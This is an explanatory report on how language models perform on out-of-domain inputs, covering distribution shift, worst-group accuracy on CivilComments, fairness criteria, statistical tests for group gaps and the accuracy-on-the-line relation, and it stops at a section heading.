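# Robustness of language models to out-of-domain inputs: performance gaps between groups and the risk of critical failures

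## What does it mean for a language model to be robust to unexpected inputs?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text and uses them to write continuations, such as answers, translations, summaries or code. Developers fit its rules to examples, nowadays a large part of the public web, instead of writing them by hand. They then check how often the model is right on examples it has not seen. Robustness is how well that performance holds up when inputs differ from the training examples. For instance, a chatbot may handle a question about chest pain well in standard English but badly in a dialect that rarely appears in writing.

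In statistics, a set of examples comes from a distribution, which determines which inputs turn up, how often, and which answer is correct for each. A model learns from examples from the training distribution, and developers grade it on examples from the test distribution. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) adds deployment, the stage at which the finished model is used in the real world, and describes testing as a laboratory imitation of it. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it encounters in use. An out-of-domain input, which papers often call "out-of-distribution" (OOD), comes from a distribution that training or testing did not cover, or barely covered.

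### Average-loss training and its assumption

The standard way to fit a model is average-loss training, which textbooks call empirical risk minimisation. Take n training examples, each an input x with its correct answer y. A loss function ℓ puts a number on how wrong the model's output f(x) is. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make the mean loss as small as possible:

L = (1/n) · [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

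In a language model's first phase of training, x is a stretch of text, y is the word or word fragment that comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to y. The loss is about 0.7 when that probability is 0.5 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

Every example has the same weight, 1/n, in the average loss L, so each group affects L only in proportion to its share of the examples. If one group supplies 90% of the examples and another 10%, cutting the large group's mean loss by 0.1 lowers L as much as cutting the small group's by 0.9.

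Low average loss on past examples is useful only if future inputs resemble them. Formally, this assumption is that all examples, past and future, are drawn independently from one distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). If it holds, a random sample held back from training gives a fair estimate of how the model will do later. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, describes how the field evaluated models this way for decades, randomly splitting one dataset into a training part and a test part. Scores on GLUE, a popular set of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to over 90 less than a year later. During the same years, a series of studies found that models with top scores on random splits failed on text from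 another genre or population, or when the same problem was worded slightly differently. A random split cannot reveal such failures, because both parts share the dataset's peculiarities.

### Three ways in which a distribution can change

A distribution over inputs x and answers y factors into two parts, either of which can change: p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), where p(x) is how often each input occurs and p(y|x) is how probable each answer is for a given input.

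Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while the distribution of correct outputs for each input, p(y|x), stays the same. It occurs, for example, when developers train a translation system on edited prose and users then give it forum posts full of slang and typing errors. The users' sentences differ from the training sentences, but the correct translation of any given sentence has not changed. A model that had learnt p(y|x) for every input would therefore lose no accuracy, but real models have learnt it well only for inputs like their training examples.

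Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, p(y), while the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a filter for abusive comments might rely on a word that occurs in 50% of abusive comments and 5% of harmless ones. On a site where one comment in ten is abusive, a comment with that word has a 53% chance of being abusive. On a politer site, where one in a hundred is abusive, the chance drops to 9%. A filter that still assumes the first site's rate of abuse will therefore flag mostly harmless comments on the second.

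In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a word that used to signal a negative opinion but that speakers adopt as slang for something good. A sentiment classifier that learnt the old usage then misinterprets the new one, and training it on more text from the old period would only reinforce the error. The same problem occurs in medicine when a new guideline changes the correct answer to an old question.

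### New domains, shifting shares and attackers

Unfamiliar inputs also differ in where they come from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treats all data as a mixture of domains. Each domain has its own distribution (P₁, P₂, …), and the overall distribution is q₁P₁ + q₂P₂ + …, where each weight q is that domain's share of the data.

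In the new-domain case, the test data come from domains that were absent from training. In the WILDS task of detecting tumours in images of lymph-node tissue, an image classifier of that period reached 93.2% accuracy on new slides from the hospitals used in training, but 70.3% on slides from a hospital not included in training. For language models, a new year can also be a new domain, because its texts contain events, products and words that appear in no earlier text.

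In subpopulation shift, only the proportions of different groups change between training and use. Every group was present in training, so no domain is new. A group here is a subset of inputs defined in advance by a trait of the people concerned, a feature of the text, or a feature together with the correct answer. For example, a health service faces this shift if it builds its assistant on questions from mostly young users and a few pensioners, then opens it to pensioners in general.

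The two shifts are not sharply distinct. Koh and colleagues point out that a domain may appear in training so rarely that it is effectively new. The two shifts can also compound each other. In their satellite image dataset, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. The performance gap between world regions appeared only when the researchers tested on the later images.

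"Domain" has no precise definition, according to Hupkes and colleagues. The word covers genres, topics, levels of formality and the usage of different language communities, such as speakers of African-American English and Standard American English. In practice, researchers decide what counts as one domain, and that decision determines whether they classify a failure as a new-domain failure or a group failure.

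This report is about inputs from people who want a correct answer and happen to write, speak or live differently from the people most represented in the data. Inputs crafted to make a model fail are a separate problem. Mucsányi and colleagues class them as adversarial because the test examples are worst cases by design. For language models, the familiar kind is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's safety training. An attacker searches for the one input that breaks the system, so the risk can't be judged from the average user's experience.

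### Worst-group accuracy

Subpopulation shift is easy to put into figures. Suppose that a model meets two groups. Group A sends 90% of the inputs and gets correct answers 96% of the time. Group B sends 10% and gets them 70% of the time. The average accuracy is

0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 70% = 93.4%

Now let the groups become equal in size:

0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 70% = 83%

The average has fallen by more than ten points, although neither the model nor any single user's experience has changed. The first average was also a poor description of the errors. Out of 1,000 inputs, the model gets 36 wrong from group A and 30 from group B, so group B accounts for 45% of the mistakes with only a tenth of the inputs.

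Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is 70% in both versions of the example. As long as the inputs within each group stay the same, average accuracy cannot fall below worst-group accuracy, however the groups' shares change. Group robustness means good performance on every group, judged by the worst one.

The measure requires someone to name the groups beforehand, so a group that nobody named can fare worse than the reported minimum. It also doesn't cover domains that were absent from the test. The smaller the group, the less certain its score, which is one of several statistical problems in comparing groups.

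An early result on text shows that a model's average accuracy can be far higher than its accuracy on the worst group. Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, to recognise toxic comments on news articles. They measured its accuracy separately for comments mentioning each of eight identities, such as female, Muslim or Black, and split each of these groups into toxic and harmless comments. Average accuracy was 92.2%, but accuracy on the worst group was 56.0%, where random guessing would give 50%. A known cause of such gaps is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the answer that holds for most training examples but fails for some groups. For example, Hupkes and colleagues recount that toxicity classifiers of the time gave high scores to the sentence "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" occurred so often in toxic comments. DistilBERT is tiny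 by current standards, so the size of its gap is not a guide to current models, but a high average can still coexist with near-chance accuracy on one group.

### Out of which domain?

All of these definitions assume that one can compare the training distribution with the distribution in use. This comparison is possible with DistilBERT and a fixed set of news comments, but it is difficult with a model trained on much of the web, for several distinct reasons.

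Language models are trained on very broad data, and almost any kind of text a tester can think of has probably appeared online somewhere. *Contextures* (2025), a theoretical work on how such models form their internal representations, argues that it is enough to study subpopulation shift for these models, because a test sample of a kind wholly absent from such a large training set is very unlikely. This view is helpful for dialects and smaller languages, which are mostly present in the data at tiny shares. It fits less well where the content is new. The position paper *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points to facts that postdate training and to private documents, both of which are absent from web training data. It also describes inputs that are unfamiliar in several respects at once, such as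 a doctor's question about a new drug in a new patient population.

Robustness is also hard to test because developers of many leading models disclose their training text only in part or not at all. Hupkes and colleagues found in 2022 that this left researchers unable to tell whether supposedly novel test words were new to a model. They added a category to their classification, "assumed shift", for studies that presume a shift without being able to verify it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its training data, and still fail when users' goals or ways of interacting change. A good score on "unfamiliar" text is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, unless the tester has some reason to believe that the text was unfamiliar to the model.

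Developers train language models in stages, first on raw text (pretraining), then on example instructions with good responses, and then on people's preferences between responses. Each stage has its own data distribution, so Wang and colleagues call an input x out-of-distribution for stage k if its probability under that stage's data is below some threshold. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary for pretraining but unfamiliar to the instruction stage. The model then has the knowledge it needs but fails to follow the instruction, and giving it more knowledge would not fix the problem. The same could happen with a dialect that appears in web text but hardly ever in the example instructions.

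To be certain that an input is out-of-domain, researchers have to control what the model was trained on. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 that should contain practically no misspellings. It then tested the model on text with one typo in each of a chosen percentage of words. The typos are almost certainly new to the model, and the percentage controls the size of the shift. However, a toy model trained on children's stories may behave quite differently from a commercial chatbot, which encounters typos routinely. For large models, "out-of-domain" in practice means "probably rare in training", so claims about their robustness to such inputs carry the same uncertainty.

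### Serving no group badly and serving all groups equally

Group robustness is easy to confuse with a family of fairness criteria that require equality between groups. The best known comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Let Y be the truth (1 for an emergency, 0 for none), Ŷ the model's verdict and A the person's group. The model satisfies equalized odds if

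Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

Equalized odds means that real emergencies have the same chance of being recognised in both groups, and harmless cases have the same chance of a false alarm. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires equality only for real emergencies (Y = 1). A perfect model meets both criteria, but Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor which always gives the same verdict also satisfies equalized odds trivially.

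The criteria specify the difference in performance between groups but not the overall level of performance. In a hypothetical example, a triage model receives 100 real emergencies from each of two groups, and its developers consider several versions of the model.

| Version | Caught in group A | Caught in group B | Gap | Worst group | Missed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 80 | 15 | 80 | 25 |
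| Group B improved | 95 | 85 | 10 | 85 | 20 |
| Group A then made worse | 85 | 85 | 0 | 85 | 30 |
| Everyone told to wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |

Unlike the second version, the third satisfies equal opportunity, but moving from the second to the third helps nobody in group B and leaves ten more people in group A without urgent care. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and work through a similar case in cancer screening. They trace it to the usual procedure, which maximises accuracy subject to equality. The way to close a gap that loses the least accuracy is to flip the verdicts the model is least confident about. Both groups have such verdicts, so the procedure improves results for one group and worsens them for the other. When they ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness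 360, the gap closed in this way.

Hardt and colleagues argue for the equality criterion because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data on that group. The argument is plausible for a lender, who loses money by misjudging good customers. In triage, however, the patients of group A would bear much of the harm until the incentive led to better data. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept equality measures as a diagnostic warning but object to using them to choose which model to deploy. They propose instead that every group must reach a set minimum rate, regardless of the rates for other groups.

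That is close to group robustness, though worst-group accuracy can also hide differences between models. The second and third versions of the triage model both score 85, even though one is plainly better. Only the total number of missed emergencies or the full list of rates by group shows the difference.

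## How is a gap between groups measured, and when is it real?

To measure a gap, a tester chooses the groups, labels each test example with its group, scores the model on each group, and reports the worst score or the gap with its uncertainty. A choice at any of these steps can create a gap, hide one or change its size. CivilComments, the WILDS dataset of comments on news articles, is a useful running example because Koh and colleagues documented their choices and their doubts about them.

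### Choosing and labelling the groups

The dataset has about 450,000 comments. At least ten crowdworkers (paid online annotators) judged whether each comment was toxic, and the majority verdict was treated as correct. Crowdworkers also marked which identities each comment mentioned. Koh and colleagues use eight identities and split the comments that mention each one into toxic and harmless, which gives 16 groups. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. The published group sizes imply that at least 46% of the test comments belong to no group.

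The split by toxicity matters because a model can be equally accurate for two identities but make opposite errors. It might be right about 90% of the comments mentioning each identity, but wrongly flag harmless comments that mention one and miss abusive comments that mention the other.

CivilComments groups comments by who they mention, not by who wrote them. A comment about Black people is in the Black group even if its writer is White, and a Black commenter's remark about road repairs is not. This suits a site with anonymous users, but it means that the dataset can't be used to measure whether a classifier works well for Black writers.

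Labels for the people themselves are harder to get. Some testers infer them, and *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) examines this practice using a US method that assigns each person a probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic groups. Wrong labels bias the measured gap, and a larger sample does not remove that bias. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for one group and 70% accurate for another, and a fifth of the people labelled as belonging to each group actually belong to the other. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the model's errors, the tester will measure 86% and 74%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20. Chatbot tests often signal the group through a cue in the prompt, but the cue may not represent real users. In multilingual tests, a bad translation can be mistaken for a model error.

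### Worst score, averages over groups, and the gap

Average-loss training left DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy at 56.0%, 36 points below its average. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested several small models of the time on CivilComments, again with average-loss training, and found low worst-group accuracy: 65.6% for BERT (2018), 61.0% for RoBERTa (2019), 51.8% for DistilBERT and 14.7% for GPT-2 (2019). DistilBERT's score rose to 59.6% when the researchers used group labels to pick the final version of the model, with no change to the training method. These figures are old, but researchers still use the benchmark. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned BERT on a subset of it in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*.

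With G groups and accuracy Acc₁ to Acc_G in each, the usual summaries are:

- worst-group accuracy = min(Acc₁, …, Acc_G)
- adjusted accuracy = (Acc₁ + … + Acc_G) / G
- gap = max(Acc₁, …, Acc_G) − min(Acc₁, …, Acc_G)

Adjusted accuracy is the accuracy a model would have on a test with the same number of examples from each group. Pan and colleagues use it in their derivations because it changes smoothly, whereas the lowest group accuracy has kinks where one group replaces another as the worst. Class-balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on each class, here toxic and harmless, and can be computed without group labels.

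These measures can point to different groups. Koh and colleagues trained a version of DistilBERT to keep the larger of two mean losses low, one on toxic comments and one on harmless ones, and published its results by identity. The last two columns below follow from their accuracies and group sizes.

| Identity mentioned | Harmless comments (% right) | Toxic comments (% right) | All comments (% right) | Class-balanced (%) |
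|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 88.4 | 75.1 | 86.4 | 81.8 |
| Female | 90.0 | 73.7 | 87.8 | 81.9 |
| LGBTQ | 76.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| Christian | 92.6 | 69.2 | 90.4 | 80.9 |
| Muslim | 80.7 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Other religions | 87.4 | 72.0 | 85.1 | 79.7 |
| Black | 72.2 | 79.6 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| White | 73.4 | 78.8 | 74.9 | 76.1 |

The model's overall accuracy is highest on comments mentioning Christians, because only 9% of them are toxic and it rarely flags the harmless ones. But of the 16 groups, the model is least accurate on toxic comments mentioning Christians and most accurate on harmless ones mentioning Christians, so the 23-point gap between the best and worst groups lies within one identity. Overall accuracy is lowest on comments mentioning Black people, though by less than a point, while class-balanced accuracy is lowest on those mentioning LGBTQ people.

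The table also shows that the model wrongly flags 28% of harmless comments mentioning Black people and 7% of those mentioning Christians, but misses more of the abuse in comments mentioning Christians. Worst-group accuracy gives both kinds of error the same weight. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this as a drawback, since a site might care more about one than the other.

The measures agree better when compared across many models. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and found that class-balanced and adjusted accuracy tended to rise with worst-group accuracy, while worst-case precision tended to fall. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were flagged correctly. A model can catch more toxic comments in its weakest group by flagging more comments of every kind, so a high worst-group score can come with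 many false alarms. In medicine, this means healthy patients are sent for tests.

The gap is the riskiest of these measures to use alone, because it also shrinks when the model gets worse on the best-served group, as in the triage example. When there are few groups, reporting each group's score separately for each correct answer avoids most of these problems.

### How low the worst score falls by chance

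Suppose that a model is right exactly 90% of the time in each of 20 groups and that a tester has 100 examples from each. There is no gap. The observed scores still vary, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

The lowest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors below the true value:

90 − 1.87 × 3 ≈ 84%

The highest is about 95%, so the tester will typically find a gap of 11 points between groups that the model serves equally well.

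More generally, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied six ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst, and found that all of them overstate the true differences. For the variance of the scores, the overstatement has a simple form:

expected variance of the observed scores = variance of the true scores + mean of the squared standard errors

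In the example, the true variance is zero and each squared standard error is 0.0009, so the observed scores spread by about 3 points by chance alone. Subtracting an estimate of the average squared standard error from the observed variance corrects the bias. In a simulation that divided 5,000 people into more and more groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. Comparing a model's differences across 40 languages with those across 15 age bands would therefore tend to make language look like the larger problem, even if the true differences were equal.

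The usual way to put an interval around such a summary is the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and recalculates the summary each time. Resampling adds a second layer of chance to the one already in the data and roughly doubles the sampling variance. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people, each group with a true accuracy of 80%. The ordinary 95% bootstrap interval did not contain the true variance between groups, which was zero, in any of 1,000 runs. After a correction for both layers of chance, the interval contained it in 99.7% of runs.

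The correction can change a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then compared how often it correctly classified high earners in different age and racial groups. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences between groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

The CivilComments gap is far too large for chance to explain. The smallest of the 16 groups, toxic comments mentioning other religions, has 520 test examples, and average-loss training reached 57.4% accuracy on it, 35 points below the average. If the comments are independent, the 95% margin is only about 4 points either way. Scores also vary with the randomness of training. Over five runs that differed only in their random starting conditions, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, compared with 0.1 for average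 accuracy. The worst group also changed between runs. The mean worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, below the 57.4% for other religions, so some other group must have done worse in at least one run. A difference of two or three points between two models' worst-group scores on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### How many examples a tester needs

The number of examples needed to detect a gap depends mostly on the size of the gap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true accuracies in two groups. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm (the 5% level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (80% power), the number per group is approximately

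n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For accuracies of 90% and 85%:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

Detecting a ten-point difference, such as 90% against 80%, takes about 200 examples per group, while detecting a two-point difference, such as 90% against 88%, takes about 3,800. If a group sends 1% of a system's inputs, a random sample must contain about 68,000 inputs to include 680 from that group. Testers therefore usually have to seek out examples from small groups.

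Testing many groups makes it harder again. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when no gap exists. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a software toolbox for medical imaging that would work as well for text, combine several standard safeguards:

- The tester sets a minimum group size and fixes the comparisons before seeing any results. Picking out the worst-looking group afterwards and testing only that one is a way of finding gaps in noise.
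- Each score gets a Wilson interval, which remains sensible for small groups. If a model is right in 20 cases out of 20, the interval runs from 84% to 100%, where the simplest textbook formula would give no uncertainty at all.
- A permutation test shuffles the group labels many times and checks how often a difference as large as the observed one turns up by chance.
- The Holm–Bonferroni correction makes the threshold stricter as the number of tests grows. With 16 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/16, or about 0.003, the next below 0.05/15, and so on.

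The correction increases the sample needed to tell 90% from 85%, from about 680 per group to about 1,250 at a threshold of 0.003. The minimum group size excludes small groups from the analysis, which Lum and colleagues warn may further marginalise the people in them.

### Intersections and groups without labels

Broad groups can hide a severe failure where two traits meet. Suppose that 10% of users are over 70, that 10% write in a dialect, and that the traits are independent, so 1% of users have both. The model is right 60% of the time for those users and 90% of the time for everyone else. Accuracy for the over-70s as a whole is then

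0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 90% = 87%

and it is the same for dialect writers. A report on each trait separately would show two gaps of about three points, and nobody would see the 30-point one. Dividing a group always leaves at least one part scoring no higher than the whole, so a finer breakdown can only lower worst-group accuracy or leave it unchanged. Worst-group scores from tests with different numbers of groups are not comparable for this reason, even before chance comes in.

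CivilComments is large, but it has too few comments about some groups to measure accuracy on them reliably. Koh and colleagues therefore tripled the size of the original test set and merged the rarer identities. Their "other religions" group combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist and atheist with the remaining faiths, and "LGBTQ" combines gay, bisexual and transgender. They left out mental illness for lack of data, though accuracy on it seemed higher than on the other groups. They thought accuracy would be difficult to estimate from this dataset on comments that mention several identities, and suggested writing test sentences from templates instead. Templates can produce any number of examples, but the sentences may not resemble what people write.

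Recent statistical work mostly tries to draw sound conclusions from small samples. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) compare the rate of favourable decisions in a group with the rate among everyone else. If the counts of favourable and unfavourable decisions inside and outside the group are all at least 30, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the counts, and simulates many plausible pairs of rates. They then infer a real difference only if the range that holds 95% of the simulated differences excludes zero. The method also extends to other measures. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) presents the same framework.

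Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small to judge. If half of all people receive an unfavourable decision, at least nine members of a group of ten must receive one before the result counts as evidence of a disadvantage. If 90% of all people receive one, the group needs at least 35 members, all with unfavourable decisions. Similarly, a model with a true error rate of 10% will make three or more mistakes in ten cases 7% of the time, but four or more only about 1% of the time, so three mistakes are weak evidence of a higher rate. When a group is below the minimum size, a test cannot detect even total failure, so finding no significant gap is not evidence that the model serves the group well.

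Another approach uses unlabelled data (cases whose correct answers have not been recorded), which are usually plentiful. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) estimates how probable each answer is from the scores that several models give to the same case. On hospital records, this reduced the error in estimates of group performance by a factor of 5.3 for groups defined by sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age, compared with using the labelled cases alone. However, if all the models make the same kind of error on one group's cases, a relation between scores and answers that is fitted to all groups together may miss that failure.

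None of this helps with a group that nobody has labeled. No CivilComments group covers immigrants, for example, so a classifier that flagged every comment about them could still have a good worst-group score. Public rankings of language models often don't break results down by group. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) proposes leaderboards that let users define their own slices of the test and compare models on them. As more people look at more slices, they will find more real failures but also more gaps that arise by chance from sampling, so a gap found by browsing needs to be confirmed on a fresh sample.

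Class labels can partly make up for missing group labels, since any test with correct answers has them. Without group labels, Yang and colleagues picked the final version of each model by its accuracy on the worse class. Worst-group accuracy on CivilComments was then on average 3.2 points below that of the best achievable choice, compared with 13.7 points when they picked by overall accuracy. Using the worse class probably works because the weak groups in such datasets are often concentrated in one class, and it would do little for a group whose errors are spread over both.

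### Real gaps with different causes

A gap can be statistically certain even though the model handles the same case equally well in every group. Suppose that a medical assistant is right on 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones, whoever asks. In group A, 80% of the questions are easy. In group B, 40% are. The accuracies are

A: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%

B: 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 75% = 83%

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor generally has different accuracy in groups whose cases differ. They suggest a weighted evaluation, which gives group B's easy questions more weight until its mix matches group A's. In this example the gap disappears, so the mix of questions explains all of it. If the gap had remained, the model would have been doing worse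 on group B's questions than on comparable ones from group A.

When some correct answers are more common in one group than in another, comparing accuracy separately for each correct answer is more informative than comparing overall accuracy. This is why CivilComments separates toxic from harmless comments. Sutariya and Petersen found that a skin lesion classifier's accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because malignant lesions were more common in some groups than in others. Its AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one, did not differ significantly.

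AUROC can also hide a gap. In the same authors' study of chest X-rays, AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but the rate at which the model wrongly labelled patients with disease as having "no finding" did. The model's scores ranked patients about equally well in each group, but applying a single cut-off to everyone produced different error rates. Koh and colleagues decided against a measure related to AUROC for CivilComments because it assumes that a site can set a separate cut-off for each group.

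A gap may matter whatever the weighted comparison shows. Group B in the example still gets wrong answers 17% of the time, nearly twice as often as group A, and a developer might reasonably respond by improving the model on hard questions. Weighting also requires someone to identify what makes a question hard. Pfohl and colleagues add that if the test data misrepresent the people who will use the system, neither the plain comparison nor the weighted one is reliable without assumptions about how the data became skewed.

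Koh and colleagues could not determine how much of the 36-point gap in CivilComments comes from the model and how much from harder or noisier comments. Annotators may disagree more about comments on some identities, which would make the labels for those comments less reliable. One check would be to train a model only on comments about one identity and see how well it does, but comments mentioning Black people make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model.

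## Does good performance on familiar text carry over to unfamiliar text?

Good performance usually carries over, but with some loss. In comparisons of many models, those that are more accurate on familiar inputs (new examples from the training distribution) tend to be more accurate on out-of-domain inputs too, though nearly all of them do worse on out-of-domain inputs than on familiar ones. When one accuracy is plotted against the other, the models often lie along a line. Researchers studied this relation closely in image classifiers before they looked for it in language models.

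### The line between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 image models of many kinds. For each pair of distributions, they trained models on the first, measured each model's accuracy on both, and plotted one point per model. They scaled both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, so the step from 90% to 95% is as long as the step from 50% to 64%.

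For many pairs of test sets, plotting each model's accuracy on one against its accuracy on the other gave points almost exactly on a straight line. Among 219 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the line explained 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on a second test set that other researchers had built in nearly the same way as the first. On a smaller dataset, old methods such as nearest neighbours lay on the same line as neural networks. Longer training or more data from the same source moved a model along the line.

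The pattern can also hold for the group with the lowest accuracy. For the WILDS satellite images, Miller and colleagues measured accuracy on unfamiliar data only in the worst region, and the linear fit still explained 98.4% of the variation.

Theory does not guarantee that good performance on familiar text carries over to unfamiliar text. The standard result only bounds the difference between a model's two accuracies by some measure of the distance between the two distributions, so models that are equally accurate on familiar inputs can perform very differently on unfamiliar ones. In the WILDS tumour-detection task, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Developers cannot tell from accuracy on familiar inputs alone whether they face a shift like this one or one where accuracy carries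 over.

### Effective robustness

If better models are better everywhere, a high score on unfamiliar inputs may show only that a model is good in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtract what the line would lead one to expect. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

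Here acc₁ is accuracy on the familiar test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the unfamiliar one, and β(x) is the unfamiliar accuracy that the line predicts for a model with familiar accuracy x. Suppose that model A scores 80% on familiar inputs and 75% on unfamiliar ones, that model B scores 90% and 76%, and that the line predicts 68% for A and 79% for B. Then

ρ(A) = 75 − 68 = +7 points

ρ(B) = 76 − 79 = −3 points

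Model A loses less accuracy than expected and model B loses more, but B is still slightly more accurate on the unfamiliar inputs. A developer choosing a model for those inputs would therefore pick B. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method does more than raise accuracy in general.

A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse. Taori and colleagues found that image models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test with video frames. But in comparisons with the ordinary version of the same network, such models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test. They therefore recommend also measuring relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that the method causes.

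Across 204 models, training on larger and more diverse data was the only method that improved robustness to several natural shifts, and the gains were small and inconsistent. Diversity seems to matter more than amount. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of the training set without changing its distribution leaves effective robustness unchanged.

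### Early results on language

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 question-answering models, most of them fine-tuned (trained further) on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared the models' scores on SQuAD with their scores on 15 other datasets, with material ranging from Amazon reviews to medical articles. Most models followed the same trend, in which a higher SQuAD score went with a higher score on the other datasets, but the scores on the other datasets were lower than on SQuAD. The trend was the same across network types and sizes, and for models trained with two methods designed for robustness.

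The exceptions were mainly models that had little or no training on SQuAD. Some received only the passage and the question, while others also saw a few solved examples in the prompt. The best fine-tuned model beat the best model prompted with examples by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Fine-tuning GPT-type models on 1,024 examples instead of 16 also lowered their effective robustness. Part of the explanation may be that models with little or no SQuAD training were not specialised for it, so they had no special advantage on SQuAD that would disappear on other datasets. Most people now use language models by prompting a general model in the same way.

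For *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned 21 pretrained models on eight GLUE language-understanding tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources. Scores on these unfamiliar datasets were on average 20% lower, in relative terms, than on the familiar ones. The best model, ELECTRA-large (2020), fell from 89.2 to 74.6. People who had seen only instructions and a few examples scored 81.3 on the same unfamiliar datasets, so some of the model's 15-point fall may come from harder material or noisier labels. The 7-point gap between the model and people is probably a better estimate of the model's own shortcomings. Familiar and unfamiliar scores were linearly related in most cases, though the paper acknowledges a dispute over whether such findings depend on the choice of datasets.

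In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) asked whether the usual robustness tests were still hard. They collected 101 pairings from 177 publications, each matching a training set with an unfamiliar test set, then fine-tuned 19 models with between 60 million and 13 billion parameters. For 14 pairings, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar text and lost no more than 3 points on the unfamiliar set, so those pairings had become too easy to reveal much about robustness.

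Other tests still produced large drops, even for the best of the models that scored at least 85% on familiar text. PAWS-QQP, a test of recognising paraphrases, uses sentence pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings. The best model got 50.9% right, a drop of 42 points. The drop was also about 42 points on the hardest part of ANLI, which was written to fool earlier models. It was 28 points on Quoref, a reading comprehension test, and 26 on NaturalQuestions. The NaturalQuestions result is the most relevant to ordinary use, because the questions are real Google searches and weren't written to be tricky.

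These figures come from small, specialised models and offer little evidence about the size of the drop in current systems. They do show how much a model's apparent performance can depend on the choice of test.

### Whether one robustness test predicts another

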